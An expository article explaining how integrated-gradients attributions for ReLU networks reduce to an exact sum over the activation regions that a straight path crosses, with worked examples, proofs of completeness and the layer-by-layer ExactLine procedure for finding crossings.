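# Integrated gradients in ReLU networks as an exact sum over activation regions

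## ReLU networks, activation regions and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) is an attribution method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It gives each input feature a number, positive or negative, and these numbers sum to the change in the output between a reference input and the input under study. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it for deep networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their definition contains an integral, which they approximate by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points. The approximation is unnecessary for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common family, because the gradient takes only finitely many values along the path between the two inputs.

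### What a ReLU network computes

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit in a network computes its own z, called the pre-activation, as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. These ReLU layers are called hidden layers. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a bias, with no ReLU applied.

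In a classifier that last step yields one score per class, the logit, and a further function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, take the logit as the quantity to explain. For ReLU networks the choice has consequences, since softmax is a curved function and the logit is made of flat pieces. Let f(x) be a logit, or any other single number that comes straight out of the final sum. With two hidden layers it is

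f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's are matrices of weights, the b's are biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately.

Only the switching of units keeps this from being a linear model. Take some input and write down which units are on and which are off. That record is the activation pattern. Now hold the pattern fixed. A unit that is on passes its z along and a unit that is off contributes 0, so each ReLU step amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The whole expression collapses:

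f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃) = w·x + b

A function of the form w·x + b is affine, and its gradient is w everywhere. For all inputs that share an activation pattern, the network is therefore a linear model with coefficients w. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) based an explanation method on this property in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. They rewrite the network as an equivalent set of linear classifiers and interpret each one by its dominant features.

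Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and no biases. The first layer's pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. If its outputs are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the second layer's pre-activations are −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃. The network's output is the second layer's first output minus its second plus its third. When the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, the first layer outputs (x₁, x₂, 0), the second outputs (x₂ − x₁, x₂, 0), and the network outputs (x₂ − x₁) − x₂ = −x₁. This pattern holds exactly where x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁, and the gradient there is (−1, 0).

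### Activation regions and linear regions

The wedge is an activation region, a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Activation regions are convex, meaning each contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) state this as the first lemma of *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Whether a first-layer unit is on depends on a linear inequality in x. Once the state of every first-layer unit is fixed, the second-layer pre-activations are also affine in x, so their signs add more linear inequalities, and the same holds for each later layer. The region is the set of points that satisfy all these inequalities, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex. A straight path that leaves an activation region therefore never re-enters it.

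The boundaries between regions lie where some unit's pre-activation passes through zero. A first-layer unit's boundary is a hyperplane, while a deeper unit's boundary is piecewise flat and bends where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, because the formula for the deeper unit's pre-activation changes there. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) used these boundaries to recover the weights of networks from their outputs alone.

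A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. The literature often conflates linear regions with activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, some based on patterns of active units and others only on the function, and they can give different counts for the same network. A network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, because a unit can switch without changing the gradient.

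Hanin and Rolnick describe two ways that several activation regions can form one linear region. Every neuron in a layer may be off, so that switching neurons in earlier layers doesn't change the output. Or the weights may happen to give two neighbouring activation regions the same affine function. The second case depends on a coincidence in the weights, while a layer can stay off when the weights change slightly. They prove that, outside special cases, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close.

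The small network of Stargalla and colleagues is one of the special cases. It has seven activation regions, two of which are half-lines. Of the five with any area, three compute the same function, −x₂, and form a single linear region. Where x₂ is negative, the first unit switches at x₁ = 0, but the only unit that takes its output as input is off, so the function does not change. Where x₁ is positive, one unit turns off at x₂ = 0 just as another turns on, and the formulas on the two sides agree. The merged region takes up 225 degrees of the plane, so it is not convex. A straight line from (−3, −1) to (3, 2) starts and ends in it, crossing both of the other linear regions in between.

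### From one gradient to an average of gradients

People who debug linear models look at each coefficient times its feature's value. The gradient is a network's nearest equivalent of the coefficients, so an obvious first attribution is gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by its partial derivative at the input. In a ReLU network, this uses only the w of the activation region containing the input.

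Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Changing the input from the reference value 0 to 2 therefore increases the output by 1, and this increase must be due to the only feature. But the output has saturated at x = 2, where the unit is off and the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives the feature an attribution of 0.

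Their remedy is to collect gradients over the whole climb. Pick a reference input x', the baseline, which usually stands for an absence of signal (a black image, say, or an all-zero word embedding). Draw the straight path x' + α(x − x') from the baseline at α = 0 to the input at α = 1. The attribution to feature i is the change in that feature times the average of its partial derivative along the path:

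IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Here the integral reduces to a sum of two terms. For any ReLU network, it reduces to a finite sum if the path does not run along a boundary between activation regions.

That the answer equals the change in output is no accident of the example. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes with α is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1 and the result is completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'). Sundararajan and colleagues ask for two further properties, which they treat as the fundamental ones:

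- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

Gradient × input fails sensitivity in the saturation example. IG passes because features that equal their baseline values get zero attribution, so by completeness the one feature that differs gets the entire change in output. IG also satisfies implementation invariance, since it depends on the network only through the derivatives of f. Activation regions, however, depend on the implementation. Two networks can compute the same function but divide the input space differently, so they may split the same attribution into different terms.

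Deriving completeness from the chain rule takes some care when f has kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that f be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere and so integrates to 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, provided f is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

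ReLU networks are Lipschitz, so they are differentiable almost everywhere, but the gradient can still be undefined along a whole path if the path runs along a boundary instead of across it. For f = max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient does not exist at any point on the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives this as a case where the attribution does not exist. Software that sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0 still returns attributions, but they depend on how the maximum is written. They are (0, 1) for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and (1, 0) for ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both add up to 1, but they differ for the same function, which violates implementation invariance.

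### Cost sharing, and why the path is straight

The formula is much older than its use on networks. Economists have long studied how to split the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Under a rule that goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1974, each participant pays their demand times its average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero. Sarpong and Commey write out this charge with a general reference point in place of zero, which gives the IG formula.

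In 2004 Eric Friedman studied the wider class of path methods, which integrate marginal costs along a path that need not be straight. Sundararajan and colleagues drew on that work to claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions) and a condition often called dummy (a feature with no effect on the function gets zero attribution).

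Friedman's theorem concerns costs that start at zero, vary smoothly and never fall when demand rises, and it requires each share of the cost to be non-negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observe that none of these restrictions holds for neural networks and that the theorem's claim is false without them, so it does not transfer directly. A path on which some feature reverses direction satisfies all four axioms, yet it can produce attributions that no monotone path or average of monotone paths could. They repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if f never falls on any monotone path from baseline to input, no feature may receive a negative attribution. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then monotone path methods and averages over them, and the result extends to ReLU networks.

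Averages have to be included because the Shapley value is an average over every order in which the features could switch, one at a time, from baseline to input. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole change in f to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". They argue for IG on the grounds that the Shapley value takes more computation, since the number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of features.

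They used symmetry to argue for the straight path over other single paths. If swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, they should get equal attributions. According to the original theorem, only the straight path guarantees this. Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample, a rule that uses a straight path whenever the two features start equal and end equal, and a curved one otherwise. The rule satisfies symmetry because symmetry puts no condition on the other cases.

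Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by also requiring that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the attributions. When every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. The path must therefore have the same shape for every such baseline and input, and symmetry forces the path from all zeros to all ones to be the diagonal. The correction has been slow to spread, and Sarpong and Commey still list symmetry without the condition on units.

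Interpretability research offers another argument for integrating along a straight line. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses IG to measure how strongly features in one hidden layer influence features in the next, and a companion post, Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, explains the choice of path. The axes of a hidden layer are largely arbitrary, so one can rotate them until the activation vector lies along a single axis. That axis should then receive all of the attribution. A straight path from zero stays on the axis, but a bent path leaves it and, for some functions, assigns attribution to directions with no activation.

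I find...

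## How the integral becomes a finite sum

Activation regions are convex, so a straight path passes through each one at most once. A finite network has finitely many regions, so the path has finitely many crossings, which are the values of α at which some unit switches on or off. We write the crossings in order as α₁ < α₂ < … < αₘ and set α₀ = 0 and αₘ₊₁ = 1 for the ends of the path. Segment r runs from αᵣ to αᵣ₊₁. No unit switches inside it, so the gradient there is a constant, g⁽ʳ⁾.

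The integral of a constant over an interval is the constant times the interval's length. Cutting the IG integral at the crossings gives

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) Σᵣ (αᵣ₊₁ − αᵣ) gᵢ⁽ʳ⁾

where r runs from 0 to m. The gradient may not exist at the crossings themselves, but these are single points and add nothing to an integral. The segment lengths sum to 1, so this is a weighted average of gradients, and each region's weight is the share of the path that lies in it.

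*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced the first exact method for computing IG. It treats each segment as a separate short path, where a feature's attribution is the change in that feature across the segment times the partial derivative at the segment's midpoint. Adding up these attributions over all segments gives IG. Any other point inside the segment would give the same result, because the gradient is constant there.

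### A worked network

Take a network with two inputs and three ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁)

f = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 1)

The third ReLU, the top unit, is the only unit in the second hidden layer, and its value is the network's output. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 1), so the path is (2α, α).

With so few units the crossings are easy to find by hand (the next section gives a procedure for networks of any size). The pre-activation of h₁ along the path is 3α − 1, which becomes positive at α = 1/3. That of h₂ is 1 − 2α, which falls to zero at α = 1/2. The top unit's pre-activation depends on which of these two are on:

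- Up to α = 1/3 only h₂ is on, and the top unit's pre-activation is 2(1 − 2α) − 1 = 1 − 4α. It passes through zero at α = 1/4.
- Between 1/3 and 1/2 both are on, and it is (3α − 1) + 2(1 − 2α) − 1 = −α, which is negative throughout.
- After 1/2 only h₁ is on, and it is (3α − 1) − 1 = 3α − 2. It passes through zero at α = 2/3.

So the top unit is on at the baseline, turns off at 1/4 and turns back on at 2/3. A first-layer unit cannot switch twice, because its pre-activation is affine along the whole path and so changes sign at most once.

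The four crossings cut the path into five segments:

| Segment | Length | Units on | f | Gradient | Adds to IG₁ | Adds to IG₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 | h₂, top | 1 − 2x₁ | (−2, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 1/12 | h₂ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | h₁, h₂ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | h₁ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | h₁, top | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | (1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

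The last two columns add up to IG = (−1/3, 1/3).

The network outputs 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the attributions must sum to 0, and they do. The individual attributions are not zero, because the output falls to 0 by α = 1/4, stays there until α = 2/3 and then climbs back to 1. The first feature accounts for all of the fall and two thirds of the climb, and the second feature accounts for the remaining third. Gradient × input would give (2, 1), a total of 3, even though the output is the same at the input as at the baseline.

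The three middle segments lie in different activation regions, but f = 0 in all three regions. These regions are part of a single linear region, the set where x₁ ≥ 1/2, x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The linear region also contains a fourth activation region, where every unit is off, but the path does not cross it. Merging the three segments into one that runs from 1/4 to 2/3 would not change the attributions.

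The three middle segments merge because the top unit is off, which keeps the output at 0 whatever h₁ and h₂ do. This happens because the network is so small. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) studies networks whose weights and biases are drawn at random from normal distributions. In such a network, a switch can fail to bend the output only if some later hidden layer is entirely off. A layer of n units is entirely off with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one half for one unit and less than 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. In a wide random network, the three middle segments would almost certainly have had three different gradients. The result applies to weights before training, and trained weights may behave differently.

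When a network has several outputs, a unit switching on or off can affect one output but not another. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate their method with a one-layer network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score, ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3), and an insurance-style premium, ReLU(2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3). The path runs from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and an income of $50,000. The score's unit turns on a third of the way along, and the premium's unit turns off at two thirds. Only the crossing at 1/3 affects the score, whose gradient is (0, 0) before that point and (−1.7, 1) after it. The attribution is therefore 10 × 2/3 × (−1.7) ≈ −11.3 for age and 20 × 2/3 × 1 ≈ 13.3 for income. These sum to 2, which equals the increase in the score.

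### Completeness without the integral

The finite sum allows a proof of completeness that uses no calculus beyond the slope of a line. Write x(α) for the point x' + α(x − x'). On segment r the network computes g⁽ʳ⁾ · x + b⁽ʳ⁾ for some constant b⁽ʳ⁾, and so

f(x(αᵣ₊₁)) − f(x(αᵣ)) = (αᵣ₊₁ − αᵣ) g⁽ʳ⁾ · (x − x')

We add these equations over all segments. On the right, each dot product is a sum over features, and the terms for feature i add up to exactly IGᵢ. On the left, the value of f at each crossing appears twice, with a plus sign as the end of one segment and a minus sign as the start of the next. These values cancel, leaving f(x) − f(x').

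The cancellation depends on continuity. Different affine formulas give the value at the end of one segment and the value at the start of the next, and these values agree only because f does not jump at the crossing. If the ReLUs were step functions, the gradient would be zero on every segment, so the sum would be zero even when f changes. The proof needs no further conditions on f, because a continuous function with finitely many affine pieces cannot behave like Cantor's staircase, which rises even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

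In the worked network the five changes in f are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) restate the same argument for continuous piecewise-affine functions in general. They study detectors that flag false statements by language models, and how a detector's score changes as the language model's internal activations are scaled up. They split a straight path at the region boundaries and show that the change in the function is the sum of the slopes along the path in each region, weighted by the fraction of the path inside that region. They derive only the total change, since their question doesn't require dividing it among features. For their measurements, they approximate the integral with 1,000 even steps instead of locating the boundary crossings.

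### The same sum, written with jumps

The sum can also be organised by crossing instead of by segment. Let Δgᵏ be the gradient jump at αₖ, the gradient just after the crossing minus the gradient just before it. In the segment formula each αₖ occurs twice: with a plus sign next to the gradient before the crossing, and with a minus sign next to the gradient after it. Together these make −αₖ Δgᵢᵏ. The end of the path, α = 1, contributes the gradient on the last segment, written g(1), and the start contributes nothing because α₀ = 0. Hence

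IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) [gᵢ(1) − Σₖ αₖ Δgᵢᵏ]

For the worked network, g(1) is (1, 1). The jump is (2, 0) at 1/4, zero at 1/3 and 1/2, and (1, 1) at 2/3. So IG₁ = 2 × [1 − (1/4 × 2) − (2/3 × 1)] = −1/3 and IG₂ = 1 × [1 − 2/3] = 1/3, as before.

When the baseline is all zeros, the term with g(1) is gradient × input, and the jump terms sum to the exact difference between that method and IG. If the gradient never changes along the path, the two methods agree. Jumps close to the input get the most weight because gradient × input applies the input's own gradient to the entire path, but after a late jump that gradient holds only for the short stretch that remains.

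If a single unit switches at the crossing, the jump in the gradient is parallel to the normal of that unit's boundary. Near the crossing, the boundary is part of a hyperplane, and f is affine on each side of it. Because f is continuous, the two affine functions agree on the boundary, so their difference is zero there. The jump is the gradient of this difference, so it has no component along the boundary.

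The weights determine the size of the jump in the gradient when a unit switches. Near the crossing no earlier unit switches, so the unit's pre-activation is an affine function n · x + c, and n is normal to the unit's boundary. Rolnick and Körding use the same fact in reverse to reconstruct a network, recovering the direction of the unit's gradient, but not its magnitude, from the orientation of the boundary. No later unit switches near the crossing either, so the unit's output reaches f multiplied by a fixed number s. Each route from the unit to the output that passes only through units that are on contributes the product of its weights, and s is the sum of these products. The jump is s·n if the unit turns on and −s·n if it turns off. Özkan and Hirsch also rely on this factorisation, and their result on switches that do not bend the output is about when s is zero.

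Here is how it works out in the example:

- At 1/4 the top unit turns off. Its pre-activation there is 1 − 2x₁, so n = (−2, 0). With s = 1 the jump is (2, 0).
- At 1/3 and 1/2 the normals are (1, 1) and (−1, 0), but the top unit is off, so s = 0 and there is no jump.
- At 2/3 the top unit turns on. Its pre-activation is now x₁ + x₂ − 2, so n = (1, 1), and the jump is (1, 1).

The path crosses the top unit's boundary twice, and the normal is different at each crossing because the boundary bends in between. The boundary runs up the line x₁ = 1/2 to (1/2, 1/2), follows the diagonal to (1, 1), and then descends along x₁ + x₂ = 2. The path crosses the first and last of these three pieces.

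### A constant slope is not enough

The slope of f on each segment, the single number g⁽ʳ⁾ · (x − x'), determines how f changes along the path. Sotoudeh and Thakur's basic definition requires only that the line be divided into pieces along which f is affine. The slopes determine the total of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features, because many different gradients give the same slope along a given line.

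Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The two features are equal all along the path, so the two terms cancel and f is 0 throughout. By the basic definition the whole path is a single piece. But the gradient is (0, 0) on the first half and (1, −1) on the second, and IG is (1, −1). Someone who treated the path as one segment would get (0, 0) from the gradient at α = 1/4 and (2, −2) from the gradient at α = 3/4. All of these answers sum to 0, the correct total, so a check of completeness would catch neither mistake.

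Sotoudeh and Thakur note in Appendix J that the basic definition constrains only the derivative along the line, so f may be affine on the line without being affine at points right beside it. IG needs the full gradient to be constant on each piece. Their Theorem 4 shows that this holds if ReLUs are the only nonlinearity and the partition has an endpoint wherever a unit's pre-activation changes sign. The proof is that the signs of the pre-activations determine the gradient wherever it exists, and no sign changes within a piece.

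The theorem applies to the partition as the paper's algorithm produces it. The paper also describes how to reduce a partition to the smallest one that still meets the basic definition, by discarding endpoints that are unnecessary for f. This reduction is not safe for IG in general, since it would discard the crossing at α = 1/2 in the example above.

The reduction does no harm when one unit switches by itself. The slope then changes by Δgᵏ · (x − x'), which is ±s times n · (x − x'). Because the unit's pre-activation changes sign along the path, n · (x − x') cannot be zero. So if the slope stays the same, s must be zero, and the gradient stays the same too. This is why merging the three middle segments of the worked network did no harm. The reduction can go wrong only where two or more units switch at the same α, or where the path runs along a boundary.

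### Several units switching at once

The segment formula and the proof of completeness hold unchanged when several units switch at the same point, because the formula uses only the gradients on the two sides of the crossing and the proof uses only continuity. However, the jump in the gradient no longer has to be parallel to any one unit's normal.

In the example, the path goes through (1, 1), the corner where the boundaries x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 meet. The gradient jumps there by (1, −1), which is not a multiple of either boundary's normal, (1, 0) or (0, 1). A path shifted slightly to one side crosses the two boundaries separately, with jumps of (1, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to (1, −1). The gradient on the extra segment between the crossings depends on which unit switches first, but the segment's length goes to zero with the shift, so the attributions change continuously as the path moves through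 the corner.

Sometimes the jumps cancel completely, as they do along one boundary in the small network of Stargalla and colleagues.

In the random networks that Özkan and Hirsch study, ties, where two units switch at the same point on the path, have probability zero. They are more likely in convolutional networks, because units in a convolutional layer apply the same weights to different patches of an image. If two patches match in the baseline and in the input, the corresponding units have equal pre-activations along the whole path, so they switch together. A large area of uniform sky would produce many such pairs.

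### A path along a boundary

A path that runs along a boundary is a more serious problem, because the gradient can be undefined over a whole segment, which leaves g⁽ʳ⁾ without a value. In the previous section's example, max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the path and (0, 1) on the other. Moving the baseline slightly off the diagonal puts the path inside one region and gives attributions very close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the direction. Unlike at a tie, the two results do not approach each other as the move gets smaller.

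The total is still correct whichever candidate gradient is used, because the candidates differ by (1, −1), which is normal to the diagonal, and the path has no component in that direction. Bolte and Pauwels (2019) developed a general theory from this kind of fact in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*. A conservative field assigns to each point a set of permissible gradients, such that integrating any choice of them along any path recovers the change in f.

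Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, proves that for a continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces, the gradients of all the pieces touching each point form a conservative field. The main step is that where two pieces agree along a path, their difference is zero, so at almost every such moment its rate of change is also zero and the two pieces have the same slope along the path. Completeness of IG therefore holds whichever neighbouring region supplies the gradient, so it cannot be used to choose between the regions.

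Automatic differentiation, the procedure that computes gradients in machine-learning libraries, usually sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0 without notifying the user. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) follows this convention, although the standard generalised derivative at that point includes every number from 0 to 1. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) explains that if a function contains a component with a kink, automatic differentiation can return the wrong derivative, even at points where the function as a whole is smooth.

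This can spoil attributions that are perfectly well defined. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

which is a roundabout way of writing x₁ − x₂. It has no kinks at all, and IG from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (1, −1). But the path lies in the boundary of both units. With the usual convention the software finds a gradient of (0, 0) at every point and returns attributions of (0, 0), and these again have the correct sum. The remedy is to take the gradient from a region next to the path instead of from the path itself. Both neighbouring regions give (1, −1) here, so the answer is not in doubt. For max(x₁, x₂) the neighbours disagree, and IG has no value to recover.

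Softplus, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, is a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if every ReLU becomes a softplus, IG for the smoothed network converges to IG for the original. The result requires almost all of the path to lie where the original network is smooth and the smoothed gradients converge to its gradient. The diagonal path for max(x₁, x₂) does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not settle that case.

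Smoothing still produces an answer there, but the answer depends on how one writes the function. The slope of softplus at zero is 1/2 for every β, so smoothing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2). Putting a second ReLU around the first, as in ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂, does not change the function, but it changes the smoothed attributions to (1/3, 2/3).

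## Finding where the path crosses region boundaries

Computing the finite sum requires a list of the points where the path crosses region boundaries. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine procedure finds them by cutting the straight line between two inputs at every point where some unit switches. It works through the network one layer at a time, using only the values at the cuts made so far.

### One layer at a time

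ExactLine begins with the whole path as a single segment. An affine layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so it adds no crossings. Convolutions and average pooling are affine, and so is batch normalisation after training, because its rescaling constants are then fixed. For these layers, ExactLine only needs to compute the values at the two ends of the segment.

At a ReLU layer, let Q and R be the vectors of pre-activations at the two ends. Unit i's pre-activation moves steadily from Qᵢ to Rᵢ, so a fraction t of the way along the segment it equals Qᵢ + t(Rᵢ − Qᵢ). If Qᵢ and Rᵢ have opposite signs, the unit switches once, at

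t = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

If a unit's pre-activations at the two ends of a segment have the same sign, the unit does not change state on that segment. ExactLine cuts the segment at each zero crossing t it finds, in order, and passes the pieces to the next layer.

Crossings in the next layer must be found separately on each piece, because the output of a ReLU layer can bend at every cut and the pre-activations that follow are guaranteed to be affine only between cuts. A second-layer unit can be on at both ends of the path and off in the middle, so comparing only the two ends would miss both crossings.

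For a deeper layer, t gives the crossing's position as a fraction of the segment's image, but computing IG requires its position on the original path. The earlier layers together act as a single affine map on each segment. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so a point a third of the way along the segment maps to a point a third of the way along its image. The same t therefore applies at the input, and if the segment runs from α = a to α = b, the crossing is at α = a + t(b − a).

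The ratios are undefined when a layer's output is constant along a segment, for example because all its units are off. The segment then needs no further cuts, because a constant output cannot make any later unit switch.

### The worked network again

The path runs from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The first layer's pre-activations, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 1 − x₁, go from Q = (−1, 1) to R = (2, −1). Both change sign. The first unit switches at 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3 and the second at −1/(−1 − 1) = 1/2, which leaves three segments with four endpoints:

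| α | Pre-activations of h₁ and h₂ | h₁ and h₂ | Top unit's pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 | 2, −1 | 2, 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the affine part of the second layer, h₁ + 2h₂ − 1, at each endpoint. It equals 1 at both ends of the path, so checking its sign only there would reveal no crossing.

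On the first segment, from α = 0 to 1/3, the top unit goes from 1 to −1/3 and switches at t = 1/(4/3) = 3/4, which is α = 1/4. On the second segment, it is negative at both ends, so it does not switch. On the third, from α = 1/2 to 1, it goes from −1/2 to 1 and switches at t = 1/3, which is α = 2/3. Together with the segment boundaries at 1/3 and 1/2, this gives crossings at 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, the same four as before.

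The last step is to compute the gradient for each segment with an ordinary backward pass at its midpoint. The midpoints are at α = 1/8, 7/24, 5/12, 7/12 and 5/6, and the gradients there match those in the earlier table, so IG is again (−1/3, 1/3). In exact arithmetic, any other point inside a segment would give the same gradient, but on a computer the midpoint is the safest choice because it is furthest from both ends, where a rounding error could put the point in the wrong region.

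### Max-pooling

A max-pooling layer, common in image classifiers, divides its input into small windows and passes on only the largest value in each. This is piecewise linear too, and the output bends where a different component of the window becomes the largest. Suppose component m is the largest at the start of a segment. Component i catches up with it at

t = (Qᵢ − Qₘ) / ((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ))

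ExactLine computes this for every i and moves to the nearest t ahead. The component that equals component m at that point becomes the new m, and ExactLine repeats the search from there until no other component exceeds component m before the end of the segment.

Suppose a window's three values go from (3, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 3). The second value overtakes the first at t = 1/3, and the third overtakes the second at t = 2/3. The first and third are equal at t = 1/2, but both are then 1.5 while the second is 2, so this tie does not affect the output.

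Which of a window's s values is largest can change at most s − 1 times along a segment, and the algorithm recomputes s ratios after each change. A layer with w windows therefore takes O(ws²) steps per segment, compared with O(d) for a ReLU layer with d units. When a ReLU follows the pooling, it outputs 0 if the largest value is negative both before and after a change. Sotoudeh and Thakur give a combined rule that skips such crossings. Skipping them doesn't affect IG, because the window passes no gradient on either side.

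Ties between matching image patches cause more trouble here than at a ReLU layer. When the two equal values are the largest in the same window, the path runs along a boundary, as it did for max(x₁, x₂), and the gradient may not exist there.

The method extends to any layer made of finitely many affine pieces. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, also has its kink at zero, so it has the same crossings. An activation with two kinks can add two crossings per unit on each segment, while a smooth activation adds none.

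### How many segments there can be

A ReLU layer with d units can cut a segment in at most d places, leaving at most d + 1 pieces, and the next layer can do the same to each piece. After l such layers, the path has at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces, or O(dˡ) for a fixed number of layers. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that when layers have unequal widths, the number of pieces is at most the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers. This bound is 3 × 2 = 6 for the worked network, but the path has five pieces because the top unit does not switch between 1/3 and 1/2.

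With three layers of 100 units, the bound is 101³, or about a million. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare their bound with that of an earlier method for input regions of any dimension, whose worst case is O((2ᵈ)ˡ), or about 10⁹⁰ (2³⁰⁰) for the same network. Restricting the problem to a line makes the worst case polynomial in the width, though still exponential in the depth.

Real networks come nowhere near a million either. To reach the bound, every second-layer unit would have to switch within each of the first layer's 101 segments. Its pre-activation would have to cross zero a hundred times, and a third-layer unit's would have to cross thousands of times. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most ReLUs are "stable", meaning that they do not switch at all. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that, in networks with a single input and random weights, the expected number of kinks divided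 by the number of units tends to 1 as the layers widen. Each unit then adds about one kink on average over the entire real line, so the layers' contributions add instead of multiplying, and three wide layers of 100 units give about 300 kinks.

Qi and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer splitting, and describe the resulting count as the exact number of affine pieces of f along the line. Strictly, it is the number of segments between crossings, which can exceed the number of affine pieces. In the worked network, their algorithm would return 5, while f has 3 affine pieces along the path. The finer division is the right one for IG because the gradient can change at a crossing even when the slope of f along the path does not.

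### Walking from region to region

ExactLine finds the crossings layer by layer and sorts them along the path. The alternative is to find them in the order the path meets them. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders et al., 2022) does this to measure how non-linear trained image classifiers are. The paper does not compute IG, but computing IG requires the same list of crossings.

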